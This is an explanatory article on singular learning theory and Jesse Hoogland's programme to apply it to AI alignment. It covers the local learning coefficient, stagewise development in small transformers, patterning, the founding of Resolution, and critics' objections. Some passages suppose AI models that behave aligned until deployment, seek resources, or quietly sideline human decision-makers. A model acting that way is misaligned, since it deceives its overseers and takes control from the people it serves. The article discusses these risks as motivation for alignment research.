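# "SLT for AI Safety": Jesse Hoogland and the Timaeus programme to base alignment on singular learning theory

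## Singular learning theory and the study of how networks develop

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data, developed over more than two decades by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Since 2023 a small group of mathematicians and AI researchers, most of them at or associated with the organisation Timaeus, has tried to apply the theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, made the case for this approach in a July 2025 essay, "SLT for AI Safety", which draws on a few ideas from the theory and on experiments that tracked small networks through training.

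### Loss landscapes, posteriors and singular models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training compares the network's outputs with data and combines the errors into one number, the loss. Every setting of the weights has a loss, which researchers picture as a height above a space with one dimension per weight. They call the resulting surface the loss landscape. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves downhill on this surface in small steps, each computed from a small batch of data.

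SLT starts from the Bayesian account of learning, in which the learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It spreads probability over all of them, starting from a prior φ(w), and revises the probabilities as data come in. The revised distribution is the posterior. If the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data (the standard choice for language models), the posterior after n examples is proportional to

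φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)),

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. The share of the posterior that falls in some region of the landscape then depends on two things: how low the loss goes there, and how much room there is at that low loss. Most of SLT is about the room.

Classical statistics mostly assumes that models are regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and if its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. Fitting a straight line to points is a standard example. Near the best fit, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and as data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the true parameters in a bell curve. A model that fails either condition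 is singular.

Neural networks fail both. If a neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's computation unchanged. This is an example of degeneracy, SLT's term for being able to move the weights in some direction with little or no change in the loss. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, calls such built-in symmetries boring because every network has them. The interesting degeneracy varies across the loss landscape, because different ways of solving a task leave different amounts of freedom to change the weights.

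A toy model with two weights shows why the loss around a minimum can't always be treated as a bowl. Suppose the model predicts y = a·b·x and the right answer is always zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², which is zero along both axes of the (a, b) plane. Everywhere on the axes except the origin, only one of the weights can change without raising the loss. At the origin either weight can change, but changing both at once raises the loss.

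### The learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the room around a solution w₀, a low point of the loss landscape. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by at most ε. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor that matters less, and the exponent λ is the LLC at w₀. Each halving of ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ. The loss in this definition is the average over everything the data source could produce, which a finite training set only approximates.

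For a model with a single weight w and loss w², the loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. Halving ε shortens the first by about 29% and the second by about 16%. The minimum of w⁴ is flatter and more degenerate, and it has the lower LLC.

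When weights contribute separately to the loss, their coefficients add, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2. A singular model can have a far lower LLC, so twice the LLC acts like an effective number of parameters. The LLC also measures complexity in terms of description length. Lau and colleagues show that it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerated error is halved.

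The LLC differs from older measures of how "flat" a minimum is, which mostly measure curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A loss of 100w² is more sharply curved than w², but its LLC is still 1/2, because steepness changes the volume by a constant factor without changing the rate at which it shrinks. Conversely, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, also of Timaeus, used this sort of example for much of their argument against Hessian-based measures in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023).

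### What the posterior prefers

The LLC matters to learning because of a theorem of Watanabe's. Define the free energy F of a region as minus the logarithm of the total of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over that region. The lower the free energy, the larger the region's share of the posterior. For a region around a solution w₀, and for large n,

F ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n.

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of that amount. A simple but rather inaccurate solution can therefore win when there are few examples, but the more accurate solution always wins when there are enough.

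In a hypothetical case, solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. At 10,000 training examples, A's free energy is lower by about 84. The posterior odds are the exponential of that difference, so nearly all the posterior probability is on A. The free energies are equal near 19,800 examples, and within about a thousand examples around that point the posterior goes from 99% on A to 99% on B. Writers on SLT call this sudden jump between qualitatively different solutions internal model selection. It does not happen in a regular model, where the posterior tightens steadily.

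The sketch leaves out the smaller terms of the expansion, and Murfet concedes in the interview that these could matter at the sample sizes of real experiments. It also describes a Bayesian learner as it sees more data, and it is disputed whether a network trained by SGD follows anything like the same course.

### Measuring the LLC in a real network

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained weights w₀, they take steps like those of ordinary training, each computed from a small batch of data, but add random noise and a gentle pull back towards w₀ to every step. They average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at w₀, and multiply the result by n/log n. If the average loss is only slightly higher than the loss at w₀, many nearby weights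 work almost as well, and the estimate is low.

Multiplying the average loss by t = n/log n gives the right answer in the one-weight cases. The noise is set so that the sampler visits w with probability proportional to exp(−t·L(w)). The average loss under that distribution is 1/(2t) for L = w² and 1/(4t) for L = w⁴, so the products are 1/2 and 1/4.

A fair test of LLC estimation at scale requires networks whose true LLC is known, and these are rare. The best available are deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values. Lau and colleagues accurately estimated the LLC of such networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings of SGD. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images,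 even among networks whose training loss had reached zero.

For language models, there are no true values to check LLC estimates against. Murfet told AXRP that the absolute numbers are most likely wrong, and that changes in the estimate over training are more trustworthy. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler moves into a region of lower loss than w₀. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* warns users to expect a good deal of tuning. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes its own measure of local volume, counts the sampler's many passes over the data as a drawback. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed the Pythia models, a family of open language models, by several techniques and found that LLC-based estimates closely tracked how far each model could be compressed.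 This supports reading the LLC as a measure of complexity, though it doesn't calibrate the absolute scale.

### How the theory reached alignment

For most of its history SLT had a tiny following, mainly in Japan. Murfet, an algebraic geometer by training, came to it out of curiosity about deep learning. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who worked on alignment, wrote to ask whether the theory could help with that field. Murfet recalls leaving the first email unanswered and later replying that it couldn't. Murfet reconsidered after reading more of the alignment literature, and by the middle of 2023 had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, in which the jumps of the posterior might explain how structure forms in a network, somewhat as biologists explain how it forms in an embryo.

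The two communities met in Berkeley that summer. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced a two-week event beginning on 19 June, with one week of tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute and one of research talks. Lin wrote that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress probably required a breakthrough in that understanding. *Singularities against the Singularity*, the invitation to alignment researchers, expressed a more specific hope for tools that could detect phase transitions during training.

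The summit produced a proposal called developmental interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a network, usually by studying it after training. The proposal was to follow the structure as it forms, on the bet that enough of it forms in phase transitions, abrupt reorganisations like the switch from A to B, to organise the whole study around them. The LLC would be used to detect these transitions. Hoogland and van Wingerden explained the safety motive in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, writing that most of the danger lies in sudden, unwanted changes to a model's values or capabilities. Timaeus launched in October 2023 to test the idea, with four people, about $145,000 and Murfet's group at Melbourne as its main partner.

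### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues ran the main test in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They trained two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000, learned in-context linear regression, a synthetic task in which each sequence lists pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule. The model has to work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

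They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints during training, smoothed the resulting curve, and looked for plateaus, where it briefly stops rising or falling. They treated each plateau as a boundary between stages, and only then searched each stage for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
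| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases; use of word position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess that ignores the context |
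| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learning the rule from the context |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse handling of unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, with more weights going to zero |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The induction circuit, which other researchers had already described, forms in the third and fourth language stages. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A previous-token head tags each token with the one before it. An induction head then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so the model can complete a name from earlier in the text when it starts again.

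The regression model's later stages are perhaps more informative for safety. Its loss on typical sequences kept falling slowly, but it got worse at learning from context on sequences with unusually large inputs. An ordinary test set would have shown only improvement. The LLC fell sharply over the same period, by 56 in all. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that a collapse in the final normalisation layer, where many weights went to zero and the outputs stopped depending on them, caused part of this fall. Hessian measures detected only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

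The stages were fairly consistent across reruns. Five training runs of the regression model, from different random starts, all gave the same five stages. All five runs of the language model gave the same first four stages, and in three runs the last stage split further. But the boundaries depend on choices about smoothing and how flat a curve must be to count as a plateau. The search for developments also came after the boundaries were drawn and used measures picked to suit each task, so the match between developments and stages is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would have been.

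The LLC curve also didn't show every change. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the second language stage, well before the circuit changed the model's outputs, but no plateau in the curve marked this. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up. They can't fully explain the stages in which the LLC fell, because the standard account, in which the posterior trades simplicity for accuracy, predicts that it rises. Strictly, the LLC is undefined at most of their checkpoints, which are not minima of the loss. The estimates were stable there anyway, which remains unexplained. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the post that accompanied the first version in March 2024, said the work showed in-context learning emerging in discrete stages. The final abstract reports "suggestive evidence" for a link between degeneracy and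 development, and the paper leaves the question of cause to later work, which seems about right for a study of two small models.

In a progress update of February 2024, Timaeus said it now spoke of "developmental stages" instead of the "phase transitions" in its original proposal, because the changes were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps. Murfet guesses that no overall curve can show a pause in larger models, because many structures form at once in different places, and one part may be reorganising while another steadily memorises the names of presidents. It is therefore natural to measure the parts separately, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They measured single attention heads in a two-layer language model, freezing the rest of the network, and could follow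 the heads as they took on distinct roles and specialised in kinds of text such as computer code.

By February 2025 Timaeus had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year, and it said it had verified SLT's basic predictions: networks learn in stages, the stages correspond to particular structures in the data, and changes in the local geometry of the loss landscape reveal the stages. "Verified" is a stronger word than the stagewise paper uses. Timaeus also reported estimating the LLC in models with billions of parameters, often from only a few hundred samples, which removed its main worry about how much compute the method would need. It was developing finer measurements called susceptibilities, and it had organised the whole programme around an "S4 correspondence" between structure in the data, the loss landscape, training and the finished network. It acknowledged that it had not yet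 established whether the techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether any of this understanding would make AI systems safer.

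## The case that "SLT for AI Safety" makes

Hoogland published *SLT for AI Safety* on LessWrong on 1 July 2025 as a three-minute introduction to a longer series. It condenses *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper from that February by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), which gives the reasoning at length. Hoogland starts from how developers align models today, identifies two scientific problems with that practice, and proposes a use of SLT for each.

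### Alignment as a choice of data

Developers align models with the same methods that make them more capable. Every training run combines an architecture and loss function, an optimiser, and training data. Hoogland's claim is that the data is the main thing that changes when the goal is alignment. In a talk that September, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland paired the methods off:

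| Method | Data for capability | Data for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Internet text | Examples of helpful and harmless answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks of maths and code | Human preferences between answers |
| Training on data the model has rewritten | Maths and coding problems | A written set of moral principles |

When asked why data should matter more than architecture, Hoogland replied that training one architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. The claim describes current practice fairly well if "data" includes rewards and preference judgements.

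Alignment is therefore largely data engineering. Developers can't write values into a network directly, so they supply demonstrations, preferences or a constitution and hope that the network learns the intended behaviour, although many others would also fit the data. Hoogland asks which data would make that hope reasonable.

### Generalisation and learning

A toy task in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese on a grid. If the cheese is always in the top left corner during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. The two policies lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the cheese, and earlier researchers had found that networks trained this way do head for the corner. The problem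 of generalisation is that two models can behave identically on the training data but differently in deployment.

Now suppose the cheese is somewhere else in some training episodes. The data then favour the intended policy, but training can still spend a long time on a policy that heads for the corner and takes the cheese only if it lies on the way. A developer who stopped training at that point would get the wrong policy. Hoogland calls this the problem of learning, meaning that training may settle on an unintended solution even if the circumstances stay the same.

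In more capable systems, the worry about generalisation is that a deceptive model might behave just like an aligned one until deployment, or that a model's capabilities might hold up better than its alignment when circumstances change. The worry about learning is that a model might learn a dangerously simplified version of what its developers specified, or change suddenly in ways that are hard to predict. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can't give enough assurance, because models that pass the same tests may compute their answers in different ways.

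### Why a perfect specification is not enough

The short post asserts the problem of learning without deriving it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer a derivation from internal model selection. They grant that the training data specify the aligned behaviour perfectly, so that no other behaviour has as low a loss. They then compare a complex, aligned solution with a simpler, misaligned one whose loss is higher by Δℓ and whose LLC is lower by Δλ. If the smaller terms in the free energy cancel, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of the misaligned solution is

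Δλ · ln n − Δℓ · n,

and the posterior prefers the misaligned solution as long as n / ln n is less than Δλ/Δℓ.

Suppose the misaligned solution has 0.01 more loss than the aligned one and an LLC 50 lower. The LLC difference divided by the loss difference is 5,000, and n / ln n reaches that value at about 54,500 samples. At 50,000 samples the misaligned solution is still more probable by a factor of about e⁴¹, but at 60,000 the aligned one is more probable by a factor of about e⁵⁰.

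A loss gap of 0.01 could arise if the misaligned solution did worse by one unit of loss on only 1% of the examples. If it did so on only one example in 10,000, the gap would be 0.0001 and the switch would come at about 7.9 million samples. Such rare differences matter because Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. A heuristic that ignores the rare ones raises the loss only slightly and may be much simpler. If the solutions never differ in training, as with the cheese that is always in the corner, the gap is zero and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution.

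Besides simplicity, widespread patterns in real-world data may also pull a model toward behaviour its developers don't want. For instance, gaining resources helps with almost any goal, so a model may learn to seek them. A very capable system might also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor, and sideline people without openly contradicting them.

The arithmetic above applies to a Bayesian learner whose prior gives some weight to both solutions, with enough data for the approximation to hold. To extend it to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add the hypothesis that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours, and that its bias after t steps resembles the posterior's for some n that grows with t. They acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. Their main evidence is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers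 learning in-context linear regression first approached a solution with a lower LLC and then moved to one with a higher LLC, as predicted. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalised and the complex one memorised the training tasks, so the bias towards simplicity was helping.

A related conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, is that whenever SGD jumps from one plateau to another, the posterior makes a corresponding jump at some amount of data. The conjecture does not predict when SGD will jump, or imply that it will jump every time the posterior does. Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of training episodes seen so far, but only as a rough analogy. The figure of 54,500 is therefore not a forecast for a training run. Wang and Murfet write in *Patterning* (2026) that the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and Elliott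 and colleagues still listed it as an open problem in their November 2026 revision.

Taken at face value, the formula also limits when the worry applies. If each of ten trillion tokens counts as a sample, n / ln n is about 330 billion. The formula would then favour a misaligned solution whose LLC is lower by a million only if its extra loss were below about 0.000003. So the argument is strongest for behaviour that rarely affects the loss, or for the much smaller datasets used in alignment training.

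### Reading algorithms from the loss landscape

To address the problem of generalisation, Hoogland proposes using the shape of the loss landscape around a network's weights to find out which algorithm the network has learned. In a simple example from the talk, a neuron's output is always zero, so the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing what the network computes. The unused neuron therefore shows up in the landscape as flat directions, along which the loss stays the same.

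In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) name the general hypothesis structural Bayesianism. They work with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, because a program's structure is easier to inspect than a network's. A universal machine runs a program by reading its code from a tape. Murfet and Troiani let the machine misread each entry with some probability, which turns a discrete code into a point in a continuous space. They then ask how the loss changes as errors become more likely.

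Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of entry i makes the program answer wrongly on input x. In a polynomial that stands in for the loss near the correct program, the curvature linking entries i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) over the inputs. The curvature therefore reflects the program's structure, since it links entries that matter on the same inputs but not entries in separate branches used for different inputs.

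In their most detailed example, a small machine checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its code can vary in 30 directions. To second order, 24 of them have no effect on the output, and two more combine changes that cancel each other out. Only the remaining four are curved. Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one over the other.

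These results start from a known program and describe its geometry, whereas interpretability researchers have to infer the program from the geometry. For neural networks, Murfet and Troiani only hypothesize that the geometry encodes the internal structure and that researchers may be able to recover it. Some pairs of programs have different geometry, but that doesn't guarantee a difference for every pair that matters, such as an honest model and a deceptive one. Hoogland wants to try because the geometry may prove easier to interpret than the weights or activations.

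The practical tool is the susceptibility, which is the rate at which the average value of any measurable property of the network changes as the training data shifts slightly towards some other source. The average is over the posterior near the trained weights. Researchers can estimate the susceptibility from samples of the posterior for the original data, without retraining the network. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland presents it as the first term in an expansion that predicts how a model responds to a change in its data. That term is enough for small changes, and Hoogland hopes that a few more will be enough for large ones, as they often are in physics.

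### Writing them through the data

For the problem of learning, Hoogland uses the S4 correspondence, which grew out of Wang and colleagues' study of attention heads. The idea is that the structure of the data and the architecture determine the geometry of the loss landscape. That geometry and the optimiser determine the stages of training, which in turn determine which algorithms end up in the final weights. If researchers could reverse even part of this chain, they could work out what data would produce the algorithm they want.

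The position paper names the two halves of the programme "learning to read" and "learning to write", and calls the second one patterning. The word does not occur in Hoogland's post, and in February 2025 it stood for an aspiration, a gradual move from indirect to direct programming of models. Wang and Murfet gave it an equation in January 2026. Let μ be a list of measurements of a network's internal structure, h a list of the proportions of different kinds of training data, and χ the table of susceptibilities that connects them. For small changes,

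dμ = χ · dh.

In interpretability, one reads this equation from right to left to learn which structures respond to which data. In patterning, one chooses the desired change dμ and solves for the smallest dh that produces it. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) is a later primer on both uses.

The solution is a linear approximation, so it holds only for small steps. If the data affect a structure only weakly, changing that structure takes a large change in the data, and some targets can't be reached by any reweighting of the available data. The equation also leaves out the path of training, which the S4 correspondence places between the landscape and the finished network, and again relies on SGD finding the solutions on which the posterior concentrates.

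In the earlier example, if developers doubled the share of data on which the two solutions differ, from 1% to 2%, the loss gap would double. The switch to the aligned solution would then come at about 25,000 samples instead of 54,500, assuming the LLCs stayed the same. But the LLCs also depend on the data, so developers can also look for data that make the unwanted solution more complex.

Hoogland concedes that progress of this kind would not guarantee safety and would put more of the burden of risk on other areas of safety work. He doesn't explain why, but if alignment and capability share their methods, a better way of choosing what networks learn will presumably help both, as well as anyone with bad aims. "SLT for AI Safety" argues that fundamental progress may be necessary if alignment isn't on track to be solved by default. It calls SLT "one of the best bets" for a unified theory of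 deep learning, among several candidate ideas that remain mostly isolated from one another.

### From the post to Resolution

Hoogland promised three further posts, on interpretability, alignment and present-day safety, but they seem never to have appeared, and Hoogland's LessWrong page lists none of them. The programme continued in papers, which filled one large gap, reinforcement learning. The position paper had named this as a further challenge because an agent's own actions help determine the data it learns from. Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Their theorem covers deterministic environments in which the network can represent an optimal policy, but only some other environments.

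They also restate the argument about perfect specifications. Theoretical guarantees of alignment usually assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy, but a posterior may give more weight to a simpler policy that falls outside the safe margin. For example, a policy of acquiring resources in every environment might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each. This is an inference from the formula, which their experiments did not test.

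In June 2026 Hoogland, Murfet and others from Timaeus joined members of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute to found a nonprofit research organisation. Its research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the organisation's original name, Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would become Resolution, because a new formal verification startup was also called Sequent. The new name alludes to the resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting a singular shape in a form that is easier to analyse.

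Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is many times Timaeus's 2025 budget, but it is weak evidence of confidence in SLT because it funds a portfolio of approaches, "all of which could fail", according to the launch post. The portfolio may also include game theory, heuristic arguments about what models know, and scalable oversight, which seeks reliable ways to judge AI work that people can't easily check.

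In Resolution's launch post, the founders give SLT a narrower role than Hoogland did in his talk, where he looked forward to controlling exactly what a model ends up with. They write that SLT might supply the "knobs" (when to intervene in training for the most effect) but not their settings (what the behaviour should be). The patterning equation has the same gap, since someone has to choose the target dμ before solving for the data. The founders look to scalable oversight for the settings. They expect learning theory to help scalable oversight in return, because a method such as debate between AI systems is useless if training can't reach its safe outcome.

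## Objections to the agenda and the replies

Hoogland's essay drew almost no comments on LessWrong. The serious criticism is of the wider programme, and much of it comes from long comment threads in 2023 and 2024. The commenters argue about whether Watanabe's theorems explain much about neural networks, and whether the explanation would make AI safer. Hardly any of them doubt the theorems themselves.

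### Why networks generalise

A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images. It can also fit random labels, so it could have learned many functions that match the training images but fail on new ones. Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the Berkeley summit, argued in late 2023 that SLT doesn't explain why networks rarely learn such functions. In Skalse's reconstruction of the SLT explanation, the posterior favours solutions with a low LLC, a low LLC means a simple function, and simple functions generalise. Skalse rejects the second step because whether it holds depends on how a model's weights map to functions.

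The counterexample is a machine with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to x⁴. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), most people would guess the constant function f(x) = 1. Skalse argues that the machine is biased towards f(x) = x⁴, because a product of five weights is zero whenever one of them is zero, which leaves the other four free to vary.

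The arithmetic in this example is not quite right. The squared error in each coefficient adds 1/2 to the LLC, whether the coefficient is one weight or a product of several. Every solution therefore has an LLC of 5/2 once the data determine the polynomial, and the extra volume around x⁴ appears only in the logarithmic factor. The example can easily be repaired by making the coefficients the first to fifth powers of five separate weights. The LLC is then about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant, so x⁴, the less plausible function, does have the lower LLC.

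Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that SLT does take the mapping into account, since the LLC depends on it as well as on the data and the prior. He also cited Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data after n examples is about λ/n when n is large. This result does concern generalisation, but by the same formula the repaired machine needs less data to learn x⁴ than to learn the constant. Skalse complains that such guarantees are relative to the prior built into the machine, and are useful only if that prior suits real-world problems.

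Murfet largely agreed, but distinguished two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks SLT comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Murfet wrote that SLT's results are far from answering the second question, that some people at the Berkeley meeting had believed otherwise, and that Skalse's criticism of the messaging was fair. Murfet saw SLT's value for now in studying phase transitions and emergent structure, where Skalse also expected it to help.

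Another defender of SLT replied that the polynomial machine's symmetries, unlike a neural network's, are the same almost everywhere. In a network that computes a function from straight pieces, two neighbouring pieces can line up, and the joint between them can then slide without changing the function. Simpler functions therefore have more of this freedom. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but that it was still an extra assumption.

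Skalse's own explanation is that the mapping from weights to functions is heavily biased towards simple functions, and that training behaves roughly like picking at random among the weight settings that fit the data. One commenter pointed out that any mapping with a short description has some bias of this kind, including the mapping for polynomials, which generalise much worse. Neither side, then, had explained what is special about neural networks.

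The researcher Ege Erdil asked in a separate thread what SLT adds to accounts like Skalse's. Erdil counts how many weight settings, at some finite precision, produce each function. Functions with more settings are simpler, and training tends to find them. In the toy model y = a·b·x, SLT distinguishes the origin from the other points on the two axes, but every point on the axes computes the same function, so Erdil saw no reason to care which one training reaches. A commenter answered that training stops before reaching the axes exactly, and that a small error in the weights raises the loss less near the origin than elsewhere on the axes. Erdil accepted that the theory describes its limit correctly but could not derive a new prediction from it. Erdil also noted that if smoothness were essential, networks should have generalised worse as developers moved to lower-precision arithmetic, and they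 had not.

Murfet's answer to Skalse on a related point applies here. The size of a region adds only a constant to the free energy, while the λ·log n term measures the extra precision that each further reduction in error requires. The difference is real but smaller than SLT's advocates sometimes suggest, because even a fixed penalty for complexity produces a switch from a simple solution to an accurate one as data accumulate. SLT changes the size of that penalty and gives researchers a quantity they can estimate around a single trained network, without counting every parameter setting that implements a function.

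### Whether the limit describes real networks

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who has measured the LLC in small networks, raises a more technical objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. SLT holds the number of weights fixed while the data grow without limit. Vaintrob agrees that, for any fixed network, SLT's formula is right for a Bayesian learner with enough data. But in the worst case, the amount of data needed is exponential in some power of the number of weights. The formula also requires the singularity to be exact.

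An example with one weight shows why exactness matters. The loss w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. Adding a small imperfection, so that the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², raises the LLC to 1/2, the value for a regular model with one weight. The two terms are equal when each is one millionth, and a learner with n examples can distinguish losses that differ by roughly 1/n. With well under a million examples, the learner therefore behaves as if the minimum were singular, even though the theorem about unlimited data gives the regular value of 1/2. Vaintrob expects small imperfections like this nearly everywhere, because a network usually only approximates the neat solution a theorist has in mind. For realistic models, the argument that SLT is mathematically correct is therefore "true but boring".

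Vaintrob acknowledges that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so the essay gives two cases where SLT's prediction appears to fail. The first is modular addition, which is adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Other researchers analysed networks that learn this task using mean-field theory, a physics technique for systems with very many parts. Experiments with SGLD, the sampler used to estimate the LLC, confirmed their predictions. In their solution, each neuron draws its input weights at random from one fixed distribution, and the network gets roughly the right answer because the neurons' errors average out. The leading term in the free energy is then an amount per neuron given by an integral over that distribution, whereas SLT predicts a rational number determined by the geometry of one singular point.

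The second case is a network that multiplies two matrices to reproduce a target matrix. An exact Bayesian formula exists for this case, and it depends only on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each direction. SLT's approximation works if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger, with n much greater than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero value. In the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for an α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4 the hundredth value is 0.16 of the first and the thousandth is still 0.06, so there is no clear point below which the values can be treated as zero. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. The essay calls this example particularly damning, but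 it leaves out most of the mathematics and suggests possible answers to the objection, such as that factorising a matrix may be a poor model of learning in general.

Vaintrob nonetheless admires Timaeus's experiments, including those on attention heads and on how a model responds to shifts in its data, but objects to what people take them to confirm. Free energy, susceptibility and the estimated LLC (which Vaintrob calls a heat capacity) are quantities from statistical physics, and they are meaningful whether or not a singularity controls them. SLT predicts that the estimated LLC will level off as more data enter the estimate, but in the cases of interest it doesn't, even approximately. In Vaintrob's view, the experiments therefore support a thermodynamic reading of machine learning but do not test SLT proper.

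The closest thing to a reply came earlier, when Murfet told Skalse that experiments would have to settle whether the infinite-data formulas hold at realistic sizes, and that the formulas had worked surprisingly well in small models with little data. Vaintrob once leaned the same way, writing under Skalse's post that realistic networks have enough data to show approximate singularities. If the later essay is right, it weakens some parts of Hoogland's case more than others. The definition of a susceptibility does not require a singularity, but the argument that a perfect specification is not enough uses λ·log n directly, so its crossover points would move, perhaps a long way.

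### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

Even a flawless theory of the posterior would not describe how large networks are trained. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), an explainer by Olli Järviniemi, has its sceptical character object, "this is not SGD". The reply concedes that SGD moves only locally, so a barrier in the landscape can keep it from reaching a solution that the posterior favours. Evidence for a link between SGD and the posterior came from a toy network that has to store many features in few dimensions. Researchers found that its loss dropped sharply under SGD when the LLC changed sharply, and that the posterior had matching transitions. The posterior also had some transitions that SGD did not go through.

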